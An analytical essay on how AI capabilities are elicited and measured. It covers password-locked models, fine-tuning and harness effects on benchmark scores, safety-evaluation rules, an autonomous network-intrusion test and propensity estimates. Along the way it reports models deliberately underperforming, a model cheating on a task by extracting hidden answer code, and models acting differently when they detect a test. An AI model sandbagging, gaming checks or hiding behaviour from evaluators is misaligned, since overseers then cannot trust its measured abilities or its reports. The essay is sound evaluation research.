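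Lewis also describes cases in between. A glass might have one of two properties that together make glass fragile, and gain the other when struck. Likewise, a model might be able to add single digits and keep track of columns but not handle carries until a demonstration supplies the missing step. A glass might also lose one property that makes it fragile and gain a different one, so that it breaks, but not because of its original fragility. Similarly, a fine-tuned model could reach the right answers by a new method without using the old one.

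The comparison with packing is imperfect because packing is separate from the glass, while a password lock is in the model's own weights. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, a philosophical discussion note, reports a disagreement over whether anything inside an object can mask its dispositions or make them finkish. If nothing inside an object can do this, a locked model is not disposed to solve the plain problem. It is still disposed to solve the problem when given the password, and these experiments require only that disposition.

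Guardo used this distinction to criticize the ideal-conditions analysis. In one version of the ideal conditions, Kripke's speaker has an enlarged brain. Guardo argues that what a thing is disposed to do depends on the properties it actually has, and no human being has such a brain. The ideal conditions would therefore give the speaker a new disposition to answer with the sum, instead of revealing one she already has.

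He compares this to a radio that is switched off and tuned to one wavelength. It would be odd to say that the radio is disposed to receive a second wavelength under ideal conditions if those conditions include retuning it. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so including it among the favored conditions may be like retuning the radio. A longer output limit or a clearer question is more like switching the radio on.

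The evaluator could reply that fine-tuning is fair as long as it changes nothing relevant to the ability, but applying that test requires an account of the ability. Martin warned of a similar circularity in defining dispositions. If we say that a fragile glass would break when struck, other things being equal, we have to say which things, and the natural answer is the glass's dispositions. Lewis considered holding all of the glass's internal properties fixed instead, but a glass that can't bend or vibrate can't break either. Similarly, requiring the model's weights to stay fixed would rule out fine-tuning altogether.

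### Ten examples and a million

Even without a strict definition, training a model on ten examples is very different from training it on a million. Ten answers to four-option questions contain at most 20 bits of information. Greenblatt and colleagues tested their models on about 3,000 MMLU questions, and listing the answers would take about 6,000 bits. If training on ten examples raised a model from guessing to a high score on such a test, the model must already have had most of what it needed. A million examples could contain up to two million bits, more than enough to teach the facts from scratch.

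The number of examples is only a rough guide, because a model may learn nothing from most of them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model absorbs. Before the model trains on an example, its loss on that example is the number of bits needed to encode the right label using its predictions. If it gives the right label a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. The excess description length (EDL) is

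EDL = sum over all training examples of (loss before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits, and end with a loss of 0.2 bits. The first gets there after one example and has absorbed 1.8 bits. If another 999,999 examples follow without improving it, the total is still 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples and absorbs about 900 bits. Both models have the same loss before training and the same loss after it, but the second learned far more from the examples. If the labels are random, the expected EDL is zero, because the model can't learn anything from them that would help with new questions.

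*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that when training elicits an existing ability, a few bits in a single example can often recover much of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits how many parameters training may change. Changing only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap it measured.

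Still, a few bits of information can sometimes be enough to pass a test. In Taylor and colleagues' study, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to a perfect score, including models that nobody had locked. The opponent always replied the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. A player who goes first has at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 possible sequences of moves, so specifying the winning one takes less than 10 bits. As with the tuned prompts that made BERT answer "jazz", the training supplied the answer. An evaluator therefore has to compare the information a model absorbed in training with the information needed to pass the test. This is easier for a list of unrelated facts than for a rule, which a short demonstration might convey in full.

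Another proposed way to tell eliciting an ability from teaching it is the speed of learning. Donoway and colleagues expect an elicited ability to appear almost at once, since one example may be enough to show which of several things the evaluator wants. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example answered with "4" shows which is wanted. Teaching a task with many separate parts should take longer. If there are 100 parts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover them all, and progress speeds up as the model learns the last missing parts.

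However, a model can also improve quickly because it has learned the format of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Slow learning does not prove that the ability was absent, either. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some models from the start of training, and these learned more slowly than the others even though they also had the ability.

Improvement on tasks outside the training material is better evidence of a hidden ability, but a lack of improvement proves little. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked both programming and mathematics in one model, demonstrations of one also helped recover the other, even when each had a different password. Oak, which was locked only on the security exercises, hardly improved on them after training on other tasks, although it had the ability.

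Taylor and colleagues also found that training an unlocked model on one programming transcript raised its score on a mixed set of reasoning problems by 10 percentage points, as much as training on those problems did. This was a drawback for them, because it meant that such improvement could not identify the models that had been locked. But it is fairly good evidence that the training revealed an ability rather than taught it. A programming transcript is unlikely to teach a model to solve unrelated reasoning problems, so the model could probably have done better on them all along.

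The clearest evidence that a hidden ability was already present comes from changes that teach the model almost nothing. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on a few of the weak model's answers, which were no better than what the locked models already wrote. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. These answers could hardly have taught the models to do better, so the training must have recovered some of the ability they were hiding. The same reasoning applies to switching off attention heads, since removing parts of a network doesn't add knowledge of chemistry or law.

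An evaluator can judge what the training material contains by reading it, without looking at any scores. But Taylor and colleagues trained on each demonstration many times and kept the stage of training with the largest gain on the test, and choosing that stage requires the answer key. The EDL also requires labels, but it is calculated the same way whether or not they are correct. An evaluator could fine-tune a model on sums done Smith's way, without carrying, and measure how many bits it absorbs. If one example were enough for either Smith's method or addition, the model would be equally close to both, and the EDL would not show which of them it had been following. This doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know how little training it takes to get correct sums.

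## Puzzle scores that change with the test setup

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so there is always some doubt about whether it revealed an ability or added one. Changing only the test setup leaves the weights alone, but then it is unclear how much of the score is due to the model and how much to the software around it. This was at issue in two disputes over puzzle scores, a low one in 2025 and a high one in 2026.

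### Disks and boats

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They could make each puzzle harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers without changing the rules. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3.

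On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved most puzzles with seven disks but very few with eight. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models run into the same fundamental limitations as ordinary ones, but on larger puzzles.

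The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It objects that the longest answers exceeded the output limit, that some river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models did well when they could answer in another form.

The objection about length is easy to check. To move the largest of *n* disks, a player must first move the other *n* − 1 out of the way and then move them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, including the chain of thought. The last column assumes that each move takes about ten tokens.

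| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could have listed the moves for 15 disks, since the list would exceed the output limit even at two tokens per move. But the list for ten disks takes up a sixth of the limit, and a model could write out the solution for eight disks about 25 times before reaching it. The output limit therefore explains the failures at 15 disks but not the collapse at eight.

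A constant error rate per move does not explain the drop either. At such a rate, a model that solved seven disks 80 percent of the time would still solve eight disks 64 percent of the time. The reply suggests that models are to some extent aware of their limits, and some did stop early, remarking that the pattern continues. This explanation is plausible for a list of a thousand moves, but less so for one of 255.

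In the river-crossing puzzle, several people and their bodyguards have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's bodyguard unless their own is present. With three seats in the boat, at most five pairs can cross. The test included puzzles with six or more pairs, so even a model that proved these impossible would have scored zero on them. This is an error in the test, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves.

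Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles in July 2025. The models they tested still had trouble at around eight disks, even when allowed to solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, so the output limit was not the whole problem. But in river crossings that had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These large puzzles are easier than their size suggests. So many pairs can cross only if the boat has at least four seats, and then two pairs can go over and one can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across.

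To support the objection about the form of the answer, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they produced one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen recommends separating a model's understanding of an algorithm from its execution of the steps. I agree, but if the two are separate, success at writing the program doesn't refute the Apple result. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, and the computer makes the 32,767 moves. The models could evidently state the procedure but not reliably carry it out, much as Qwen3-32B wrote correct formulas but often failed to apply them to large numbers.

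### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of simple computer games that nobody explains to the player. A model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It has to work out from the results what the actions do and how to win. The official instructions say little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

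Each game has several levels. For a completed level, the score is

score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the median number among the people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as they did gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. The foundation also gives later levels more weight and caps the reward for beating the human figure.

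According to the foundation, people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates from the public records of play that the average tester would have scored only 48 percent. The human standard is therefore also a result under favorable conditions, since it leaves out the people who got stuck.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent, which the company found surprisingly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the official setup, which discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters,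 the setup also dropped the oldest parts. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, without the reasoning behind its earlier moves.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One, retained reasoning, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next. The other, compaction, replaces an overlong record with a summary. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

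Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised the score much further with different software. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happened on the screen, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.35 percent on the same public games, with the same weights. But whenever a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

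### One model, 100 percent and 70.3 percent

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The adapter lets a model use the memory features that its developer built for it, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. These are the scores on the 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models and does not publish:

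| Reasoning effort | Standard (percent) | Adapter (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9 percent, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts with the 62.7 percent from the standard setup.

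Which company appears to have the better model depends on the test setup. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent in the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 in that setup. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives one figure per model, and GPT-6.2 leads there with 100 percent to Claude Fable 5.2's 97.72 percent.

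A score of 70.3 percent can also reflect very different weaknesses. A model could get it by completing every level with about 19 percent more actions than people needed, or by playing most games perfectly and failing the rest. The September results suggest that GPT-6 Astra's main problem was failure to finish. Across 80 public and unpublished games at six levels of effort, it solved only 167 of the 480 combinations in both setups, although its scores with the adapter were nearly perfect.

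ARC Prize publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard setup shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes an artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under them. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize runs the tests itself, keeps most of the games secret, and publishes recordings of the play. The ARC Prize testing policy says that labs, researchers, policymakers and the public should be able to audit its methods.

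The policy also aims to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure. By that standard, the adapter seems to me the fairer condition, because the human players, though they had no notepad, could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. If the ability being tested is learning an unfamiliar game, having to cope with losing one's train of thought after every move is an auxiliary demand. One could reply that deciding what to write down is part of the intelligence the benchmark is meant to measure. In that case the standard setup tests a real ability, but one the human players never had to use.

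### Where the model ends

Which score belongs to GPT-6.2 Astra depends on what counts as GPT-6.2 Astra. Harding and Sharadin propose a rule they call the fixed-point perspective. If a feature of the surrounding software stays the same in all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. Whatever varies is a background condition, like the lighting in a room where someone is trying to identify forged vases. So they identify a language model with its architecture and weights alone, though they regard this as largely a convention, to be judged by its usefulness.

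The rule works well for the output limit in the Apple study. The experimenters chose the limit of 64,000 tokens, and others could choose a different one, so it belongs to the background. The failures at 15 disks therefore don't show that the model lacks an ability. If the network's architecture had imposed the limit, the limit would have been part of the model.

But the rule doesn't determine whether a list of moves or a program is the better answer to the Tower of Hanoi. The model is the same in both cases, and the software around it may be too, but the tasks differ. People who argue about which result shows what the model can "really" do disagree about which ability to measure, and no choice of boundary around the model will settle that.

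For ARC-AGI-3, what counts as part of the model depends on whose evaluations we include. Until July 2026, the foundation's official tests discarded every model's hidden reasoning between actions. If we included only those tests, the forgetting would count as part of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI retains the reasoning in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, so if we went only by the company's own practice, the memory would count as part of the model instead. If we include everyone's evaluations, neither the forgetting nor the memory is fixed, and both are background conditions.

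I think this last answer is right. It means that 70.3 and 100 percent are both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra under stated conditions, not for the model alone. Any score depends on a setup, because the network only produces probabilities and other software has to show it the grid and pass on its moves.

Oddly, the rule allows the boundary to move while the weights stay the same. If OpenAI made retained reasoning permanent, so that nobody could test the model without it, it would be fixed in all later evaluations and so become part of the model. Something similar has happened before. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, chain of thought began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. The foundation also acknowledges that it can't see what happens behind a company's interface, where a model may already be using tools. In practice, outside evaluators have to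 treat whatever the company provides as the model.

Harding and Sharadin add that very complex software around a model may amount to a new model. The system Zeng and colleagues built, with its programs and repeated runs, could reasonably be called a new model, and its 95.35 percent would then not be GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Retained reasoning is a much smaller addition. Compaction is in between, since it rewrites the record that the model's next moves depend on.

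### Reasons that don't depend on the score

Even if every score measures a model and a setup together, some setups are better than others for a given purpose. An evaluator can defend a setup without circular reasoning if the reason for choosing it would be just as good had the score been different. The two objections to the Apple study that concern arithmetic and logic meet this condition. Anyone could have worked out before the experiment that 15 disks require 32,767 moves, or that six pairs can't cross in a boat with three seats. Lawsen made these points only after the models had failed, but they would hold even if the models had succeeded.

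The suggestion that models stopped early because they predicted a long answer is weaker. It came from looking at failed attempts and would need support from other tasks, such as evidence that the same models also stop early on easy lists of 255 items.

The ARC Prize Foundation explained its objections to special software in April 2026, months before either Astra model was tested. It argued that scores obtained with software written for these games would measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote it. The foundation had some evidence for this. With software that researchers had developed on a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another.

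This is a good reason to keep a system like that of Zeng and colleagues off the official list, but it does not justify discarding a model's reasoning after every move. Retained reasoning is a general feature and contains no hints about the games. After OpenAI published its results in July, ARC Prize defended its setup by saying that it avoided settings specific to one company so that comparisons would be fair, according to The Decoder. The technology site Noqta reported at about the same time that François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, would allow general settings available to all of a company's customers but not software "custom-made to solve the benchmark". That distinction also predates GPT-6 Astra's scores.

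OpenAI's main reason for its settings was that it trains its models with them and uses them in its products. This was true before anyone ran the benchmark, and it would have been true even if the settings had lowered the score. But OpenAI looked for this explanation because the score was low, and it says that low scores on public benchmarks had led it to similar discoveries before. It would have had much less reason to look for faults in a setup that made its model look good. Each correction found this way may be sound, but together they will tend to raise scores.

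The choice of reasoning effort could introduce the same bias. OpenAI's 99.9 percent came from the high setting, while the maximum setting scored 98.6 percent. With the adapter, the choice makes little difference because all six scores lie within 3.2 percentage points of each other. In the standard setup, scores range from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, and low effort did worse than none, which few people would have predicted. An evaluator who reports only the best score in that setup is relying heavily on having seen the results before choosing the setting.

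One remedy is to fix the test conditions before the next model arrives. In September, ARC Prize announced that it would report results from both setups from then on, so when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nobody had to choose the adapter in response to that model's score. OpenAI had switched on the same two settings in July to explain a disappointing result, but by November they were an announced condition of the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra could have failed under them.

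## Safety evaluations of what a model cannot do

A poor test setup that makes a model look bad at puzzles mainly hurts the model's developer. In a safety evaluation, the same fault could lead a company to believe a model is harmless when a skilled user could get it to help build a weapon or break into a computer network. Safety rules therefore call for evaluators to seek the best performance they can get on a dangerous task.

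### One success and many failures

Let *C* be the set of conditions that users could create for a model with their prompts, tools, software and further training. Let S(*c*) mean that the model completes a certain dangerous task under condition *c*. Then:

The model can do the task: for at least one *c* in *C*, S(*c*)

The model cannot do the task: for every *c* in *C*, not S(*c*)

A single success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it under the conditions tested. The claim that the model cannot do the task means that it would fail under every condition a user might create, including with software that nobody has written yet.

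Best elicitation would close this gap if evaluators could be sure they had found the right condition. Suppose there is a condition *b* under which the model succeeds whenever it succeeds under any condition in *C*. One failure under *b* would then prove that the model cannot do the task. But evaluators know only which of the conditions they tried scored highest. If they treat that condition as *b*, they assume that no untried condition would work better, which is the point in doubt.

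Chance widens the gap, because a model that rarely succeeds may fail every attempt in a test and still succeed for a user who tries many more times.

Failures are still evidence, and their strength depends on how often the method of elicitation finds an ability that is there. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that the model can and cannot do the task. If the method reveals existing abilities 90 percent of the time, then after a failure the probability that the model can do the task is

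(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

With a method that reveals existing abilities only half the time, it is 0.33. Password-locked models let evaluators estimate how often a method reveals existing abilities, but only for abilities that someone hid on purpose.

Evaluators also need to check a model's successes, because it can pass a task by cheating. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model's measured ability on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Passing this way does not show that the model can do the task, although it does show that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a test.

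### What the rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also comply in other ways, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026.

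The code defines model elicitation as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities to allow "an accurate measurement of the full range" of capabilities that users can likely attain. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art techniques to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The code's examples of these techniques include more computation, better tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

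An evaluator cannot tell from this alone when to stop. A model is under-elicited if its score is lower than it could have been, and nobody knows how high it could have been. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that developers' policies include a commitment to evaluate a model in a way that "does not underestimate" its full capabilities. This commitment has the same problem, because it specifies the result evaluators want but not how to recognize it. Similarly, Boghossian's first requirement is only that favorable conditions must exclude error.

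METR's own guidance is more about procedure. According to PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, an automated summary, evaluators should begin with basic elicitation, observe how the model fails, and then work on those failures to estimate what level of capability is within reach. This requires them to separate real failures from spurious ones. A small correction to the software would probably fix a failure caused by a wrongly formatted command, whereas a model that keeps pursuing a hopeless plan seems to have a real limitation.

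In its guide to evaluating autonomy, METR warns that evaluators may overestimate a model if they wrongly treat some failures as spurious. Success after a correction does not prove that the failure was spurious, because the correction, such as a hint that the plan is hopeless, may have supplied the missing ability. Evaluators therefore need a reason for calling a failure spurious that they could have given before they saw the new score.

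Overestimating what a model can do is also a problem. METR (2024) proposed an example protocol that tries to avoid being "overly conservative", because evaluators who treated every failure as spurious would count every model as dangerous.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy whose highest level of risk is "Critical". A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" and stepped up its testing of safeguards.

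This wording accounts for the asymmetry. If a company waited for a demonstrated success before acting, weak elicitation would delay its precautions. Here the company acts when it can't rule the ability out, so weak elicitation is a reason for more caution. Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule an ability out.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July leaves that decision largely open. It lists dangerous levels of ability but says the company can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will show whether a model has reached them. It says developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic concedes that people may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

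The first version of the policy was more definite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it tied levels of capability to required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. The new flexibility may be realistic when abilities change every few months. But a developer who has not fixed the test conditions in advance can choose them after seeing the scores, and in a safety evaluation the temptation is to choose conditions under which the model fails.

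### How much effort is enough

The documents offer three standards for sufficient effort: a comparison with likely misusers, a safety margin, and a budget of time or computation.

The EU code requires evaluators to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the developer's own risk scenarios, and to match the tools and software with which people are likely to use the model. Anthropic specifies the users when it describes a dangerous ability. One threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another concerns well-resourced teams, such as a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities.

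An evaluator can find out what skills, money and time potential misusers have without knowing whether the model will succeed, and that description stays the same if the model fails. This makes the description a better specification than "full elicitation". But an evaluator who matches one misuser's resources has not matched the combined efforts of everyone who will use the model. Thousands of people may try different approaches for months after release, and one of them may publish a method that works.

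A safety margin allows for improvements that the evaluator didn't find. The EU code relaxes some duties for a model that seems no more dangerous than one already on the market or one whose developer has completed a full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the other model on relevant benchmarks, and its developer must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". In 2025, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing protections if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

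A safety margin is wide enough only if better elicitation would raise the model's score by less than the margin. If the dangerous level is 60 percent on some test and the model scores 40, better elicitation must add less than 20 points. The evaluator can't determine that gain from the model's own score and has to estimate it from other models or other tests. Such estimates can be far off, since changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

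Budgets are the easiest standard to state. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The code requires enough computation for long runs and repeats, and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's requirement with what eight developers reported. It lists practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5, or at least one success in five attempts, in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

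The AI Security Institute likewise allowed five attempts, with up to 2.5 million tokens each, on a set of 70 short cybersecurity tasks. An evaluator can fix such a limit before the test and without any answers. But failure under a budget chosen for convenience is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. In the institute's test of December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million would have stopped that run after less than 4 percent of those tokens, and the evaluators might have recorded a failure.

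### The Zero Energy test

That test took place on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In April, the AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulation with a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks, and Zero Energy was the first without a deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models from OpenAI compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

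Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5 percent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra very probably succeeds reliably under these conditions. This differs from some of the mathematics problems that a model solved once in a thousand attempts, where a lucky guess could be mistaken for an ability.

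The conditions were unusually favorable in some ways:

- **Safeguards.** The institute switched off the protections that limit the models' help with cyberattacks in public use.
- **Defenders.** The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems watched for intruders and responded to them.
- **Starting access.** An error in the setup let the models reach more of the internal network at the start than the institute had intended, though they still had no login details.

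Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports further limits. The goal was narrow, one standard protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search through.

Switching off the safeguards was right for a test of ability. A model that refuses to help may still be able to, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. The EU code requires that evaluators get access to the version with the fewest safety measures. Under the code, developers should also test separately how well the safeguards hold up under deliberate attack. Because the safeguards were off, the December results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the public version.

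Because of the other two conditions, the results support only the claim that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise a well-protected simulated network on their own if they start with some internal access and no one actively defends the network. They don't show whether the models could get in from outside or stay undetected. Without defenders, an attacker can also keep trying after a failure. Three successes in ten attempts are enough if the seven failures have no consequences, but on a real network an early failure might alert the owners and end the attack.

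OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in November, and the institute thinks its results support that rating. The models received only a high-level goal and did original security research to reach it, which fits OpenAI's definition well. The setup error weakens the evidence for the part of the definition about carrying out an attack from start to finish, because the institute says the models in effect began as if an attacker already had a foothold. It plans to test attacks that start from outside separately from those that start with a foothold.

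Thesis9 reports that the institute also calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. The results are a floor for the simulated network, where the models can hardly be less capable than the evaluators have already seen. That floor doesn't carry over to a company with an active security team, where the same models might succeed less often.

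The report states only that GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the network. The institute adds that the model might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The two newer models succeeded under the same general conditions, which shows that the task was possible. Sol's failures are therefore good evidence that it is less capable than those models, but much weaker evidence that no user could get it to succeed.

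### What a model tends to do

Once a model can do something dangerous, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. Under Anthropic's policy, the safety argument about sabotage by AI systems may at first rest mainly on what the systems can't do, but later it will also need monitoring, restrictions, and evidence that the systems lack a propensity to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) accordingly argues in terms of likelihood, calling it "unlikely" that the company's models have strong covert capabilities. It lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

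A propensity, or tendency, is what a model does across the situations in which people use it. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model shows some behavior under condition *c*, and let *f*(*c*) be the share of its use that takes place under *c*. Then:

best elicited rate = the highest *p*(*c*) for any *c* in *C*

tendency = the sum of *f*(*c*) × *p*(*c*) over every *c* in *C*

Suppose one request in 1,000 asks outright for a behavior, and the model shows it in 85 percent of those cases and in no others. Its rate under best elicitation is 85 percent, but its rate across all requests is 0.085 percent. An evaluator who reported the first figure as the model's tendency would overstate it by a factor of 1,000.

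Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, measured both kinds of rate for a harmless behavior, solving problems by what the study calls non-causal means, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. Three models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) responded to ten scenarios, such as a missed deadline or a conflict between people. Each model received each scenario five times as a request for a story and five times as a request for practical advice. Shigemura found no non-causal solutions in the 300 responses.

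In 90 further trials, Shigemura asked for such solutions directly, for example by requesting a list of problems in fiction that characters solved by supernatural means. GPT-5.2 Instant produced them in 25 of 30 trials, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26 and Gemini 3 Pro in 24. The models evidently knew about such solutions, so their absence from the 300 responses does not show a lack of ability. These rates also do not measure how often the models would use a supernatural solution in an ordinary story.

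Shigemura also concludes that the models suppress what they have learned, and suggests that training on human preferences may be responsible. The evidence is thin. Human writers may also seldom end a story about an unexpected challenge with a miracle, and the study doesn't compare the models' stories with stories by humans or by models without such training. Listing supernatural solutions is also a different task from using one in a story. Shigemura alone classified the responses and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions, which would make finding no supernatural solutions more likely.

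Finding no examples in 300 responses also doesn't show that a model never produces a behavior. Shigemura gives an upper limit of 1.2 percent on the rate, at 95 percent confidence. If a model showed some behavior once in 10,000 responses, 300 responses would contain no example 97 percent of the time, but a million would contain about 100. A rate that low might matter for sabotage, though it hardly matters for miracles in stories.

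The EU code lists capabilities, such as the ability to deceive, separately from propensities, such as the tendency to use abilities in harmful ways. But it defines elicitation for both as work that enhances a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Enhancing an ability can reveal how far it goes, but a prompt that enhances a tendency to deceive changes the tendency the evaluator wants to measure. The code's other requirement, that elicitation match the model's expected use, suits tendencies much better.

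OpenAI followed this approach in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra. It ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the conditions came from actual work, OpenAI could specify them without first deciding which behavior it hoped to see.

Searching for the worst case is still useful. If a rare situation in ordinary use leads a model to sabotage its user's work, an evaluator should try to find that situation, but then has to estimate how often it arises. Test conditions can also unintentionally change a model's tendencies. METR believes that the prompts in its test software can affect how often models cheat.

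OpenAI also names evaluation awareness as a limitation, meaning that a model may recognize that it is being tested. Training or strong incentives can partly overcome this problem in a test of ability, where any real success counts, but not in a test of tendency, which has to show what the model does when nobody is testing it. If the model behaves differently once it detects a test, even 54,000 realistic tasks may measure only how it tends to behave when tested.

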